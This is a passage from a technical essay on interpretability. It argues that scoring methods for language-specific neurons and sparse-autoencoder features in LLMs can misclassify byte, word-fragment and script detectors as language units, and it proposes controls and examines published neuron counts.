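The first unit is active only on the byte E1. Suppose the tokenizer splits Georgian entirely into bytes, and Georgian is the only one of the panel's five languages whose text contains E1. Every Georgian letter is then three tokens, the first of which is E1, so the unit is active on one token in three (slightly fewer once spaces are counted). It is never active on the other four languages, so the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value and the same as for a unit that truly recognised Georgian.

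If we add Amharic to the panel, also split into bytes, the unit is active on a third of the Amharic tokens, because every Ethiopic character begins with E1 too. Georgian and Amharic then each have half of the total activity, and the entropy rises to ln 2, or 0.69. If we also add Burmese and Khmer, split into bytes in the same way, the entropy rises to ln 4, or 1.39. Adding these languages changes the same unit's score from perfectly selective for Georgian to fairly unselective.

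An entropy of 0.69 can still be low enough for selection. Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons in the largest Llama 2, but their counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so some neurons must belong to more than one language. A neuron assigned to two languages fires on more than 51.5% of tokens in both, which means its entropy is at least about 0.64. The cut-off in that model must have been at least that high.

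For this unit, the threshold is a bigger obstacle than the entropy. A neuron that detected only E1 would fail in the largest Llama 2, because it would be active on one third of the tokens in Georgian text and the threshold is 0.515. Slightly broader byte detectors would pass. A neuron active on either E1 or 83, the two bytes that every ordinary Georgian letter shares, is active on two thirds of the tokens, and a neuron active on any single-byte token is active on nearly all of them. In the first panel, where Georgian is the only language split into bytes, both of these detectors could have an entropy of 0. In a byte-level vocabulary that has merged E1 83 but keeps the third byte separate, a detector of the merged token is active on half the tokens, just under the threshold.

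Real neurons are also noisier than this, and LAPE counts any value above zero as active, however small. If the E1 detector is also active on 5% of all other tokens in every language, its entropy in the five-language panel rises from 0 to 1.14. A neuron active on 90% of Georgian tokens and 5% of all others scores 0.73. The same background activity raises the byte detector's entropy more because that detector covers fewer Georgian tokens, so with raw neurons LAPE is somewhat less likely to select single-byte detectors. SAE features are exactly zero on most tokens, which brings them closer to the noise-free case.

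### Detectors of word pieces

The second invented unit is active on every piece of a word after the first, so its share of tokens in any language is 1 − 1/f, where f is the fertility. If four languages have a fertility of 1.3 and a fifth has 12, the unit is active on 23% of the tokens in each of the four and 92% in the fifth. After normalization, the fifth language has half of the activity and each of the others has an eighth, so the entropy is 1.39 out of a maximum of 1.61. A ninefold difference in fertility produces only a fourfold difference in activity, because even languages with low fertility split some of their words. The unit is hardly selective, and its entropy would probably not be among the lowest 1%.

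The third unit is active from the fifth piece of a word onwards. Words this fragmented are rare in the four languages with low fertility, so we assume the unit is active on 1% of their tokens. If every word in the fifth language has twelve pieces, the unit is active on eight of them, or two thirds. The fifth language then has 94% of the activity, and the entropy is 0.30. The share also exceeds 0.515, so this unit could be mistaken for a neuron for the fifth language even though it responds only to the length of words in tokens.

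Under LAPE, a byte detector can easily be misclassified as a language neuron, because only one language in the panel may contain that byte. High fertility, where words split into many tokens, causes the same error only through neurons that respond to long runs of word pieces. A neuron that only distinguishes the start of a word from the rest fires too often in every language to be selected.

### The filters in SAE-LAPE

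Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) adapted LAPE to SAE features as SAE-LAPE in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. In the SAEs they used for Llama 3.2 1B, only 32 of 131,072 features are active on any one token. The 95th percentile of the features' shares of active tokens in each language was therefore only 0.0007. A threshold set there would exclude almost nothing, so they replaced it with two filters. In at least one language, a feature must be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples, which are mostly single sentences. They then assign each remaining feature to every language in which its share of active tokens is at least half its highest share. Features assigned to one language count as language-specific and the rest as language-shared.

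The 10% filter admits only unusually common features. With 32 active features per token, the average feature is active on 0.024% of tokens, about one four-hundredth of the threshold. In a language with ordinary tokenization, a detector of one particular token can't reach 10%, since even "the" makes up only around 5 or 6% of English words.

In Georgian text split into bytes, the E1 detector reaches 33%. It also automatically meets the requirement on examples, because every sentence that contains a Georgian letter contains that byte. A detector for the byte 83 passes for the same reason. The filters were meant to find features that stay active throughout a language, but a detector for a byte that occurs in every letter does this too.

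Only some of the text has to be split into bytes. Suppose a vocabulary contains most Georgian letters as single tokens and falls back to bytes for the others. The E1 detector is active on more than 10% of tokens when the missing letters make up more than an eighth of the text. If the vocabulary also joins common letters into longer tokens, a smaller fraction is enough.

A feature that activates once per word fails the 10% filter in any language with more than ten tokens per word. In Llama 3.1, a feature that recognised the end of every Amharic word would therefore fail, while a detector of the byte E1 could pass. Andrylie and colleagues note that the tokenizer of Llama 3.2 1B doesn't fully cover some languages, naming Korean, Japanese and Chinese, but their score doesn't correct for this.

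The rule that compares each share with half of the highest one is more likely than LAPE's entropy to classify a fragment detector as language-specific. The unit that is active on every piece after the first has shares of 23% in four languages and 92% in the fifth. Since 23% is less than half of 92%, the unit counts as specific to the fifth language, although its entropy is close to the maximum. This can happen only if one language is far more fragmented than all the others. If a second language in the panel averages at least two tokens per word, the unit is active on at least half of that language's tokens and counts as shared. A panel of fifteen languages probably contains more than one language with that many tokens per word.

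The filters also affect how to read the descriptions that researchers attach to features. Andrylie and colleagues had a language model describe each selected feature from the 40 examples that activated it most strongly. It described one Thai feature as a detector of the word "Thailand". But to be selected, the feature had to be active in at least 98% of the Thai examples, which were sentences from general collections, and most of them don't mention the country. Something else must account for most of its activity, perhaps Thai vocabulary, the Thai script or a frequent token, and we can't tell which from the strongest examples. Andrylie and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions based on the strongest examples miss much of the weaker activity.

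### Means, rankings and sums

Other scores replace the share of active tokens with something else, and each responds differently to the three invented units.

*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) scores an SAE feature for a language by taking its mean activation over all of that language's tokens and subtracting the average of its means in the other languages. The features with the largest differences count as specific to that language. The difference is not normalized, so being active on many tokens can raise a unit's score. If each invented unit has an activation of 1 whenever it is active, the E1 detector scores 0.33 for Georgian. The unit that is active on every piece after the first scores 0.69 for the fifth language, about twice as much, even though by LAPE it is hardly selective.

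Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, average each neuron's output over the tokens of each text, then rank the texts, 500 in each of six languages, by that average. They score the neuron by average precision, which equals 1 when every text in the target language ranks above every text in the other languages. For each language, they select the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest.

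A ranking depends only on order, so a small but consistent difference between languages is enough for a perfect score. All three invented units score 1 if only one language in the panel has the relevant bytes or the high fertility. A neuron can also be selected because it is in the lowest-scoring group. For example, a neuron that is active only on the first piece of each word is active on 77% of tokens at a fertility of 1.3 and on 8% at a fertility of 12. Every text in the fragmented language therefore ranks last, and the neuron is counted as specific to that language.

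Adding Amharic to the panel would lower the E1 detector's average precision for Georgian to about 0.5 if texts in the two languages ranked in random order. They might not, because the detector can fire on a slightly different share of tokens in each language. If each space takes one token, the detector fires on 8 of every 25 tokens (32%) in Georgian text with eight-letter words, and on 4 of every 13 (31%) in Amharic text with four-character words. In long texts with little variation, this difference alone could separate the two languages in the ranking, and the byte detector would then look like a Georgian neuron even with Amharic in the comparison.

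Kojima and colleagues left out the model's input and output layers, on the grounds that these consist of language-specific characters and subwords. But this doesn't remove token detectors from the layers in between, because the first feed-forward layer receives a vector that still contains much of the token's embedding, and its neurons can easily respond to the token itself.

The table compares the scores, assuming a panel of five languages (six with Amharic) and an activation of 1 whenever a unit is active.

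| Invented unit | LAPE entropy | SAE-LAPE label | Average precision (Kojima and colleagues) | Difference in means (Deng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte E1, found only in Georgian | 0 | Georgian | 1 | 0.33 |
| Byte E1, with Amharic in the panel | 0.69 | shared | about 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Every piece after the first | 1.39 | the fragmented language | 1 | 0.69 |
| Every piece from the fifth on | 0.30 | the fragmented language | 1 | 0.66 |

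A fourth method, parallel language-specific neuron detection (PLND), adds up a neuron's effects over a document. In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set a neuron to zero, measure how much its layer's output changes over a whole document, and keep the neurons whose effect exceeds a fixed threshold on every document in a language. They measure the change as a norm. If this is the square root of the summed squares over all tokens, the measured effect grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so a translation with nine times as many tokens would triple it even if the neuron's effect on each token were the same. With equal thresholds and whole documents, more neurons would then qualify for the language that the tokenizer splits into more tokens. Cutting all documents to the same number of tokens would remove this advantage.

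PLND also doesn't compare languages when it selects neurons, so a neuron that matters in every language can be selected for all of them. Zhao and colleagues examine this overlap separately.

### How the choice of languages changes the label

Most of these scores compare languages with one another, so a neuron "specific to Thai" is specific only relative to the other languages in the study's panel. The table below shows the panels in five of the studies, and its last column lists the languages that share Thai's lead byte, E0.

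| Study | Languages in the panel | Thai, Georgian or Amharic | Others with lead byte E0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kojima and colleagues | 6 | none | none |
| Tang and colleagues | 7 | none | none |
| Deng and colleagues | 10 | Thai | none |
| Andrylie and colleagues | 15 | Thai | Hindi |
| Rahmanisa and colleagues | 18 | Thai | Tamil |

None of these panels includes Georgian or Amharic, so their labels can't be applied to either language. In the panel of Deng and colleagues, a detector of the single byte E0 would respond only to Thai, if the tokenizer kept that byte as a separate token. The other two panels with Thai also include Hindi or Tamil, which could activate the detector and so expose it. A detector of the longer Thai prefix E0 B8 would look like a Thai neuron in all three panels.

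A selection score can mistake script detectors for language neurons in the same way. Thai is the only language in its script in each of these panels, so a unit that responds to Thai letters counts as a Thai unit. The panel of Andrylie and colleagues includes both Russian and Bulgarian, which are written in Cyrillic. A unit that is equally active on Cyrillic in both languages counts as language-shared and drops out of the list of language-specific features. A comparison of feature counts would therefore include script detectors for Thai but not for Russian. Korean and Hindi are also alone in their scripts, so their counts would include script detectors too.

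Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the neurons they identified for Chinese and Japanese overlapped, and they suggest shared characters as the cause. Shared bytes are another possible cause, because Llama 2 splits many Chinese characters into bytes and the same character has the same bytes in both languages. But the selection threshold makes pure byte detectors an unlikely explanation. In the largest Llama 2, a neuron had to be active on at least 51.5% of a language's tokens. Single bytes made up just under half of the Chinese tokens in Moon and colleagues' translation data, and less of the Japanese, so even a neuron that was active on every byte would fall short. Neurons that respond to Chinese characters whether or not the tokenizer splits them could pass, which fits Tang and colleagues' suggestion. The comparison is rough, because Tang and colleagues used Wikipedia text, where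 the proportion of bytes may differ.

### Controls

The simplest control is to add languages whose scripts use the same byte to the panel. Amharic, Burmese or Khmer can expose an E1 detector, and Lao or many Indian languages can expose an E0 detector. The added language must also reach the model as bytes, or the control fails without any sign. By Pramod's counts, Hindi is a poor choice for testing E0 in Llama 2, which keeps most Devanagari characters whole. Kannada, which reaches the model mostly as bytes, would be much better.

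Text in related scripts doesn't expose a unit that detects a longer prefix, such as E1 83. Testing for that requires another language written in Georgian letters, such as Mingrelian. Amharic is easier to test because Tigrinya uses the same script and has much more text than Mingrelian. A unit that is equally active on Amharic and Tigrinya is not specific to Amharic, but it could be detecting bytes, the script or something the two related languages share.

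Researchers can also count words or characters instead of tokens. If a word counts as active whenever any of its tokens activates the unit, a unit that responds once per word has the same share however many tokens each word is split into. This removes the disadvantage of word-level units in fragmented languages, but it doesn't remove byte detectors. Counting per character makes the E1 detector look even more like a Georgian unit, because its share rises from one third of Georgian tokens to all Georgian letters. Reading the activation only at the last token of each character would exclude the E1 detector, since E1 is always the first byte, but not a unit that responds to every byte token.

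Conditioning on token identity tests the byte explanation more directly. A researcher computes one share for each combination of token and language, instead of one per language. The E1 detector is active on E1 in both Georgian and Amharic, and silent on the other two bytes of each letter. A unit for the Georgian language should be active on more than one of the three bytes, and it should not be active on E1 in an Amharic text. Digits and common punctuation are useful because they are often the same tokens in many languages. If a unit is active on the digits in a Georgian article and silent on the same digits in a Spanish one, the digits' own bytes can't explain the difference, so the unit must depend on the earlier text. It could still be responding to Georgian bytes in that text, since attention carries information about earlier tokens forward.

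Re-scoring altered text is another option. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applies LAPE and SAE-LAPE to native text, the same text in Latin letters, and text with its words in random order. Converting to Latin letters changes both the script and the bytes, so it can't separate a script detector from a byte detector. Shuffling the words leaves the tokens inside each word largely unchanged, so a unit that depends only on the current token, or on its position in the word, should keep almost the same score.

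Deng and colleagues came closest to holding the tokens constant. They measured the activation of language-specific features on single nouns, first alone and then at the end of a Spanish sentence. The Korean feature was less active on the same Korean nouns after the Spanish text, but a detector that depended only on the current token would not have changed. Position could explain some of the drop, because a noun on its own is also at the start of the text, where activations can be unusual. The Spanish feature became more active on French and Korean nouns after the Spanish text, which is also hard to explain by the nouns' bytes. The main results cover Spanish, French and Korean, so it is unclear whether the Thai features in the same study would behave the same way.

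## Which languages are credited with the most neurons

If the neurons picked out by selection scores are often byte or fragment detectors rather than language neurons, the languages that tokenizers split most finely should tend to have the highest neuron counts. The broadest published counts only partly fit this prediction. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to four models and 21 languages, using 500 megabytes of CulturaX web text per language. They kept the 1% of feed-forward neurons with the lowest entropy, then repeated the selection at looser cut-offs up to 5%. The table shows some of their counts.

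| Language | UTF-8 bytes per character | Llama 3.1 8B, 1% | Llama 3.1 8B, 5% | Mistral-Nemo, 1% | Aya Expanse 8B, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 3 | 1,492 | 5,687 | 1,153 | 1,636 |
| Hindi | 3 | 781 | 3,199 | 310 | 459 |
| Chinese | 3 | 681 | 2,286 | 346 | 702 |
| Japanese | 3 | 638 | 2,286 | 384 | 636 |
| Maltese | mostly 1 | 617 | 5,043 | 250 | 433 |
| Korean | 3 | 556 | 1,484 | 335 | 597 |
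| Afrikaans | mostly 1 | 455 | 3,803 | 219 | 296 |
| Danish | mostly 1 | 431 | 3,344 | 171 | 303 |
| Arabic | 2 | 400 | 1,913 | 275 | 383 |
| Russian | 2 | 394 | 1,546 | 213 | 381 |
| French | mostly 1 | 269 | 1,786 | 156 | 211 |
| English | 1 | 61 | 151 | 32 | 55 |

A neuron can count toward the totals of several languages. The 21 language totals for Llama 3.1 at 1% add up to 10,074, although 1% of the model's feed-forward neurons is 4,588. Danish and Swedish share 290 neurons, which is just over two thirds of each language's set, based on the published counts. Tibetan, Hindi and Chinese share few neurons with languages in Latin script. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that complex writing systems need dedicated neurons, but they did not measure complexity.

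### Script and the cut-off

The lead of the non-Latin scripts depends heavily on the cut-off. In Llama 3.1, Korean has the sixth-highest neuron count of the 21 languages at 1% and the second-lowest at 5%. Between those cut-offs, counts grow by a factor of 2.7 to 4.8 for the seven languages in non-Latin scripts and 5.8 to 8.4 for the Latin-script languages other than English. At 5%, Afrikaans, Danish and Norwegian all have more neurons than Hindi.

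The mix of languages in the panel probably explains much of this. Fourteen use the Latin alphabet, while Tibetan, Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Russian are each alone in their script. Neurons shared by Danish, Norwegian and Swedish have higher entropy and tend to miss the strictest cut-off. A neuron that responds to Korean writing avoids this problem because no other language in the panel uses that script. A looser cut-off admits the shared neurons, and each counts once for every language it belongs to.

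However, a language with its own script does not always have a high neuron count. Arabic and Russian are each the only language in this panel that uses their script, but at 1% in Llama 3.1 both have fewer neurons than Turkish, Afrikaans and Danish.

### Amount of training data

Maltese's high neuron count is hard to explain by script or bytes. The language uses the Latin alphabet, but it has the fifth-highest count in Llama 3.1 at 1% and the second-highest at 5%. It is also a small language that probably makes up little of the model's training data.

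Other results suggest that unfamiliar languages get more neurons. Cohere built Aya Expanse for 23 languages, which do not include Tibetan, Maltese, Afrikaans, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish. At the 5% cut-off, these six and Chinese, which is supported, have the seven highest neuron counts in both the 8-billion and the 32-billion-parameter version. Some of the Scandinavian total comes from counting shared neurons three times, but that can't explain the high counts for Tibetan or Maltese.

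Llama 3.1 can barely read Tibetan, the language with the most neurons. It scored 31.6% in Tibetan on Belebele, a reading test with four answer options, where guessing would give 25%. It is therefore unlikely that most of the Tibetan neurons reflect skill in handling a difficult script. Across all 21 languages, the rank correlation between Belebele accuracy and neuron count, calculated from the published tables, is −0.54 at the 1% cut-off and −0.77 at 5%.

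Accuracy is an imperfect stand-in for training data, because tokenization may affect it too. *The Token Tax* (2025) reports that accuracy fell as fertility (tokens per word) rose in all 50 of its regressions, and about half of those results were statistically significant. It adds that languages with little training text tend to have higher fertility, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Hindi and Nepali both use Devanagari, so the script's complexity and byte encoding cannot easily explain a difference in their neuron counts. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, counted neurons for Nepali and eleven other languages at the 5% cut-off, using different text from the study that covered Hindi. Both studies include Maltese and Afrikaans, which provide a rough common scale. Relative to either of them,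 Nepali has between two and three times as many neurons as Hindi in Llama 3.1, Mistral-Nemo and Aya Expanse 8B. Nepali probably has less training text than Hindi, which could explain the gap, but so could the different related languages in each study.

The counts vary widely between the two studies. Maltese has 5,043 neurons in Llama 3.1 in the first study but 3,015 in the second, with the same score and cut-off. In Mistral-Nemo, its count rises from 2,552 to 3,611. Each count therefore applies only to one model, one set of languages and one collection of text.

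*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found more neurons for Persian and Danish than for English in four models, and suggests that models devote extra capacity to languages they know less well. The selection method could explain this more simply. LAPE uses the same activity threshold for every language, so a language that activates neurons more often in general can be credited with more of them even if none are dedicated to it. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) found that activation rates do differ among low-resource languages in Llama 3, with neurons active most often on Uralic languages and least often on Indo-European ones. The largest Uralic languages, such as Finnish and Hungarian, use the Latin alphabet, so this effect does not require byte splitting.

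A language's share of the training data does not explain every neuron count. Tang and colleagues' layer counts for BLOOM add up to 2,823 neurons for Indonesian, which had the smallest share of the six languages tested, and at most 918 for any other language. But Vietnamese, with the second-smallest share, has only 551, fewer than French or Chinese.

### Fragmentation and the small Georgian count

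At the 1% cut-off, each of the five languages with three-byte characters has more neurons in all four models than Arabic or Russian, whose letters take two bytes. Byte detectors could produce this pattern, but there are only seven languages, and they also differ in how many characters they use and how much training text they have. From the 3% cut-off onward, the pattern no longer holds in Llama 3.1, because Korean has fewer neurons than Arabic.

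Georgian letters also take three bytes, and Georgian is the clearest counterexample. These are some of the counts in the twelve-language study, all at 5%:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral-Nemo | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 6,020 | 8,239 | 5,820 |
| Icelandic | 5,033 | 5,644 | 4,303 |
| Nepali | 4,625 | 5,567 | 3,870 |
| Macedonian | 1,743 | 2,403 | 2,439 |
| Slovak | 1,940 | 2,310 | 1,924 |
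| Georgian | 1,150 | 2,028 | 2,432 |

Welsh, which is written in Latin letters, has the most neurons of the twelve languages in all three models. Georgian has the fewest in two models and the third-fewest in the other, although no other language in the panel shares its script and Llama 3's tokenizer cuts at 98% of Georgian morpheme boundaries, which suggests tokens of one letter or less. Neither a separate script nor heavy fragmentation therefore guarantees a high count. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues suggest that the differences reflect language complexity, exposure during training, similarity to well-resourced languages and the quality of the text sample.

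Georgian's low count also weakens the idea that having few distinct tokens gives a language many neurons. The proposed reason is that detectors of constantly repeated tokens pass LAPE's threshold more easily. Georgian should be an ideal case, because its alphabet is small and its letters share their first two bytes. But having few distinct tokens also leaves fewer to detect, so the direction of the effect is unclear. Neither study reports how many distinct tokens each language used.

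Splitting words into many tokens can lower a language's neuron count, because neurons that respond once per word then tend to miss the threshold. The selection may have excluded such neurons for Georgian. If so, the 1,150 that remain in Llama 3.1 could include an unusually high proportion of byte, fragment and script detectors. A small count is therefore not evidence that the neurons respond to the language.

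Chinese and Spanish made up nearly equal shares of Llama 2's training text, 0.13% each according to Tang and colleagues. The tokenizer splits much of Chinese into single bytes, but this did not give Chinese more neurons than Spanish. In the 70-billion-parameter version, Chinese has 5,153 and Spanish 6,154. However, Spanish shares neurons with French, and the threshold in that model may have been just high enough to exclude pure byte detectors for Chinese.

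### Why late layers do not rule out tokenization

In Llama 3.1, the selected neurons are concentrated in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with a peak at layers 27 and 28. Those for Tibetan and Chinese are the most concentrated in late layers. By this depth the model has combined information from many tokens, so these neurons may seem to respond to something more abstract than bytes.

A language model predicts the next token at every position, so its last layers must produce a score for each token in the vocabulary. If the tokenizer has left E1 83 as a token, the model must predict the third byte of a Georgian letter after it, and then often E1 83 again. A late neuron that raises the scores of these third bytes would be active throughout a Georgian page and would look like a Georgian neuron. Unlike an early detector, which depends on the byte just read, it would depend on the byte about to come.

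Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues examined the late layers with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its earlier layers. In Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Nemo, tokens in the expected language appeared mainly in layers 25 to 30. This supports a link between late neurons and the choice of output tokens, but it doesn't show whether the preference is for Tibetan words or Tibetan bytes, because the researchers identified the language with an automatic classifier, which gets almost no information from part of a character.

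In earlier work on the largest Llama 2, Tang and colleagues found language-specific neurons concentrated near both ends of the model. They counted about 7,000 in the second layer, roughly 100 in each layer from 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. They suggested that the first layers translate each language into a shared internal form and the last layers translate that form back into that language's vocabulary. BLOOM did not fit this pattern, because it had almost no such neurons in its early layers.

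Their layer tables also allow a check that they did not make themselves. Detectors of the current token should be easiest to form in the first layers, but in the first two layers Chinese has fewer neurons than French, Spanish or Vietnamese in all three sizes of Llama 2. The last layer is different:

| Model | Chinese | Japanese | Highest count for a Latin-script language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49 | 50 | 32 |
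| Llama 2 13B | 105 | 97 | 51 |
| Llama 2 70B | 484 | 438 | 220 |
| BLOOM 7B | 259 | not tested | 763 |

We would expect the excess in Llama 2 if some late neurons help to choose byte tokens, but neurons that help to choose whole Chinese characters would also produce it. BLOOM's training data was 18% Chinese, so its tokenizer probably splits Chinese less, and its last layer has no such excess. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the cause.

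In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) also found Spanish and Chinese neurons mainly in the final layers of three models trained to follow instructions. They think this training removed the early group. Instruction training can't be the only cause, since the Llama 3.1 model in the 21-language study had none.

One proposed explanation for language neurons is that languages use largely separate tokens during training. In the study that proposed it, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had more than 60% of their activity on one of English, Spanish, Chinese or computer code. No neuron met that threshold when the same test compared four groups of academic subjects, all in English. This favours the token inventory over the complexity of the script as an explanation, but Spanish formed its own group despite using the same alphabet as English, so a language doesn't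 need separate bytes to form one. Because the study took the same number of neurons for each language, it can't show which language has the most.

### Japanese neurons in a Persian model

A language can have a high count even if the model never learned it. Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026), in *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, ran 1,000 parallel sentences in each of eight languages through ParsBERT, a 12-layer model trained only on Persian. They applied LAPE to the entries of each layer's output vector, which are not feed-forward neurons, and assigned each selected entry to a single language. Japanese had by far the most entries. Arabic, Hindi and Russian had a few, and English, French, German and Turkish had none. The selected entries were concentrated in layer 2 and the top layers.

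Training on Japanese can't have produced these entries. Basirat and colleagues point to the difference in script and the small overlap between Japanese and a vocabulary built from Persian text. ParsBERT uses WordPiece, which normally has no byte fallback, so byte detectors are an unlikely cause. Much of the Japanese text might instead have become the unknown token, as with mBERT and Odia, or been split into single characters.

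The study does not report how the vocabulary encodes Japanese, and no other published check was found, so both possibilities remain guesses. The unknown-token explanation would also have to account for Hindi, whose script a Persian vocabulary might lack too. A separate test in the study identified both Hindi and Japanese well from the model's internal vectors, which would be surprising if both had mostly become the same unknown token. Running the 1,000 Japanese sentences through the tokenizer and counting the unknown tokens would resolve this.

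### The missing comparison

No published study was found that relates neuron counts to fertility across languages. Such a study could follow the method of *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), which examined a direction in a model's activations associated with its role as an assistant. Across 30 languages, a regression tested whether fertility and each language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, predicted the strength of that direction. With both in the regression, web share predicted strength (p < 0.001), but fertility did not (p = 0.544). Both predicted how similar the direction was across languages.

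The same regression with neuron counts as the outcome would need tighter controls, because the counts depend on the selection procedure as well as on the model:

- The model, cut-off and activity threshold have to be the same for every language, and the text should be translations of the same sentences.
- Each language should be scored separately against one fixed reference panel. Otherwise Danish is at a disadvantage because of Swedish, while Georgian has no close relative to compete with.
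- Fertility and the share of partial-character tokens have to be separate variables, since Tamil and Punjabi have similar fertility in Llama 2 but very different shares of bytes.
- The number of distinct tokens per language and the share of training data also have to be included, with web share as a substitute where developers don't publish the latter.

Twenty-one languages are too few to separate that many overlapping causes. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues have released neuron sets for more than 100 languages, and the tokenizers of their models are public, so a first analysis of more languages would need little new computation. It could show whether languages that tokenizers split into small fragments have more neurons than expected from their training data, but finding out what those neurons respond to requires examining them individually.

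## Single units that respond to parts of a character

Some of the clearest examples of units that respond to part of a character come from a very small model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on an Anthropic research model with one layer and 512 feed-forward neurons. Because the model has only one layer, they could trace a feature from the text that activates it to the tokens it makes more likely, which is much harder in a model with thirty layers. They focused on a set of 4,096 features, called A/1, and examined a few that were easy to check, including one that responds to Arabic script and one that responds to Hebrew script.

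Arabic and Hebrew letters take two bytes each in UTF-8. The model's tokenizer keeps the most common characters whole and often splits others into two tokens. For example, it splits the Arabic letter ث into the bytes D8 and AB. Feature A/1/3450 is usually active only on the last token of a split letter, while feature A/1/3399 is active on the first.

### The Arabic and Hebrew features

To test whether A/1/3450 follows Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues scored every token by how much more probable it is in Arabic-script text than in the full training data. By this measure, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. A score like LAPE, which counts every activation above zero, would therefore make the feature look less selective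 than its strong activations are.

Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the script measure is 0.74. It is below 1 partly because the feature does not activate on the first bytes of split letters. In a random sample, the feature also did not activate on five instances of the prefix ال ("the"), where a third Arabic feature was active instead. So the model uses several features to represent Arabic text, and a researcher who found only one would see unexplained gaps in its activation.

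A/1/3450 must respond to the preceding byte as well as the last one, because the last byte, AB, also ends the letter ë and the quotation mark «. The attention step can supply information about the preceding byte. The feature is also active on Farsi and Urdu, so it isn't specific to the Arabic language. It is best described as a script detector whose activity also depends on where the tokenizer cuts the letters. A unit like this would have counted as an Arabic neuron in the 21-language neuron counts, because Arabic was the only language there in its script.

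Hebrew is similarly split between features. A/1/416 responds to Hebrew script, with a correlation of 0.55, and is weakly active on some other non-Latin scripts. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the correlation is not higher partly because a complementary feature, A/1/1016, is active on the byte D7 and predicts the bytes that complete a Hebrew letter.

A/1/1016 is a byte detector in the sense used here, but on ordinary text it would be very hard to distinguish from a Hebrew detector. Every Hebrew letter begins with D7, and no character outside Unicode's Hebrew block does. D7 is therefore much stronger evidence of a script than E1, which several scripts share. For Georgian, the pair E1 83 is a closer equivalent than E1 alone.

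A selection score would have the same problem. If no other language in the panel used Hebrew letters, this feature would have an entropy of 0, like the invented E1 detector.

### Output weights and ablation

Activations show when a feature responds, but not whether the model uses it. Bricken and colleagues looked at this in three ways.

A feature's output weights estimate how much it raises or lowers the score of each token in the vocabulary. "Towards Monosemanticity" computes them by multiplying the feature's direction by the weights between the feed-forward layer and the output, which is a close approximation in a one-layer model. For A/1/3450, most tokens have weights near zero, but a small separate group has high weights. This group contains Arabic characters and partial-character tokens, especially D8 and D9, the first bytes of the common Arabic letters. When one letter is complete,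 the feature raises the probability that another will begin.

They then ablated (removed) the feature. They ran a text through the model as far as the feed-forward layer, subtracted the feature's contribution from every token, and let the rest of the computation continue. In one short passage where A/1/3450 was active throughout, removing it made all the Arabic-script tokens less probable and the full stop, which Arabic shares with other scripts, more probable.

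For the third test, they did the reverse. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, fixed the feature at its highest observed value and let the model continue. They report that the generated text matches their interpretation of the features.

These checks matter because a feature can look interpretable without the model having learned anything. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the result. Many of its features were still active on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Single-token features can therefore come from the text and the autoencoder alone. Effects on the output are better evidence, because the autoencoder isn't trained on the part of the model that produces them. A Georgian feature active on the bytes E1 83 would also have to be tested for effects on the output before anyone could conclude that the model uses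 it.

The evidence is strongest for A/1/3450, the only one of these script features whose ablation the paper describes in detail. For A/1/1016, the paper reports what the feature predicts but not how much worse the model does without it. However, the main Arabic and Hebrew features recur in a second model trained from a different random starting point, where their closest matches had correlations of 0.91 and 0.92 with the originals.

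### Prefix and suffix features in Tamil and Chinese

Tamil is a closer parallel to Thai and Georgian because its characters also take three bytes each. The tokenizer usually splits them into two tokens, one for the first two bytes and one for the third. The letter ண, for instance, becomes E0 AE and A3. Based on the arithmetic of byte-level BPE, Georgian characters should split the same way, with E1 83 as the first token. Like Thai, Tamil has two prefixes, which are E0 AE and E0 AF.

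In a smaller set of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues describe a pair that alternates through Tamil text. One feature is active on a character's prefix and makes a third byte more likely. When that byte becomes the next token, it activates the other feature, which predicts the prefix of the next character. The two features are not directly connected. Bricken and colleagues compare such groups to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states.

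The pair of features for Chinese is slightly different because common characters have their own tokens and rarer ones are split. One feature is active on whole characters and on the last piece of a split character, since either can be followed by a new whole character or a new prefix. The other is active only on prefixes and predicts their endings.

| Feature | Active on | Makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
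| Arabic, A/1/3450 | usually the last token of a split letter | Arabic letters and the first bytes D8 and D9 |
| Arabic, A/1/3399 | first token of a split letter | — |
| Hebrew, A/1/1016 | the byte D7 | bytes that complete a Hebrew letter |
| Tamil, first of the pair | E0 AE or E0 AF | a third byte |
| Tamil, second of the pair | the third byte | the prefix of the next character |
| Chinese, first of the pair | prefixes of split characters | the endings of those characters |
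| Chinese, second of the pair | whole characters and last pieces | a whole character or a prefix |

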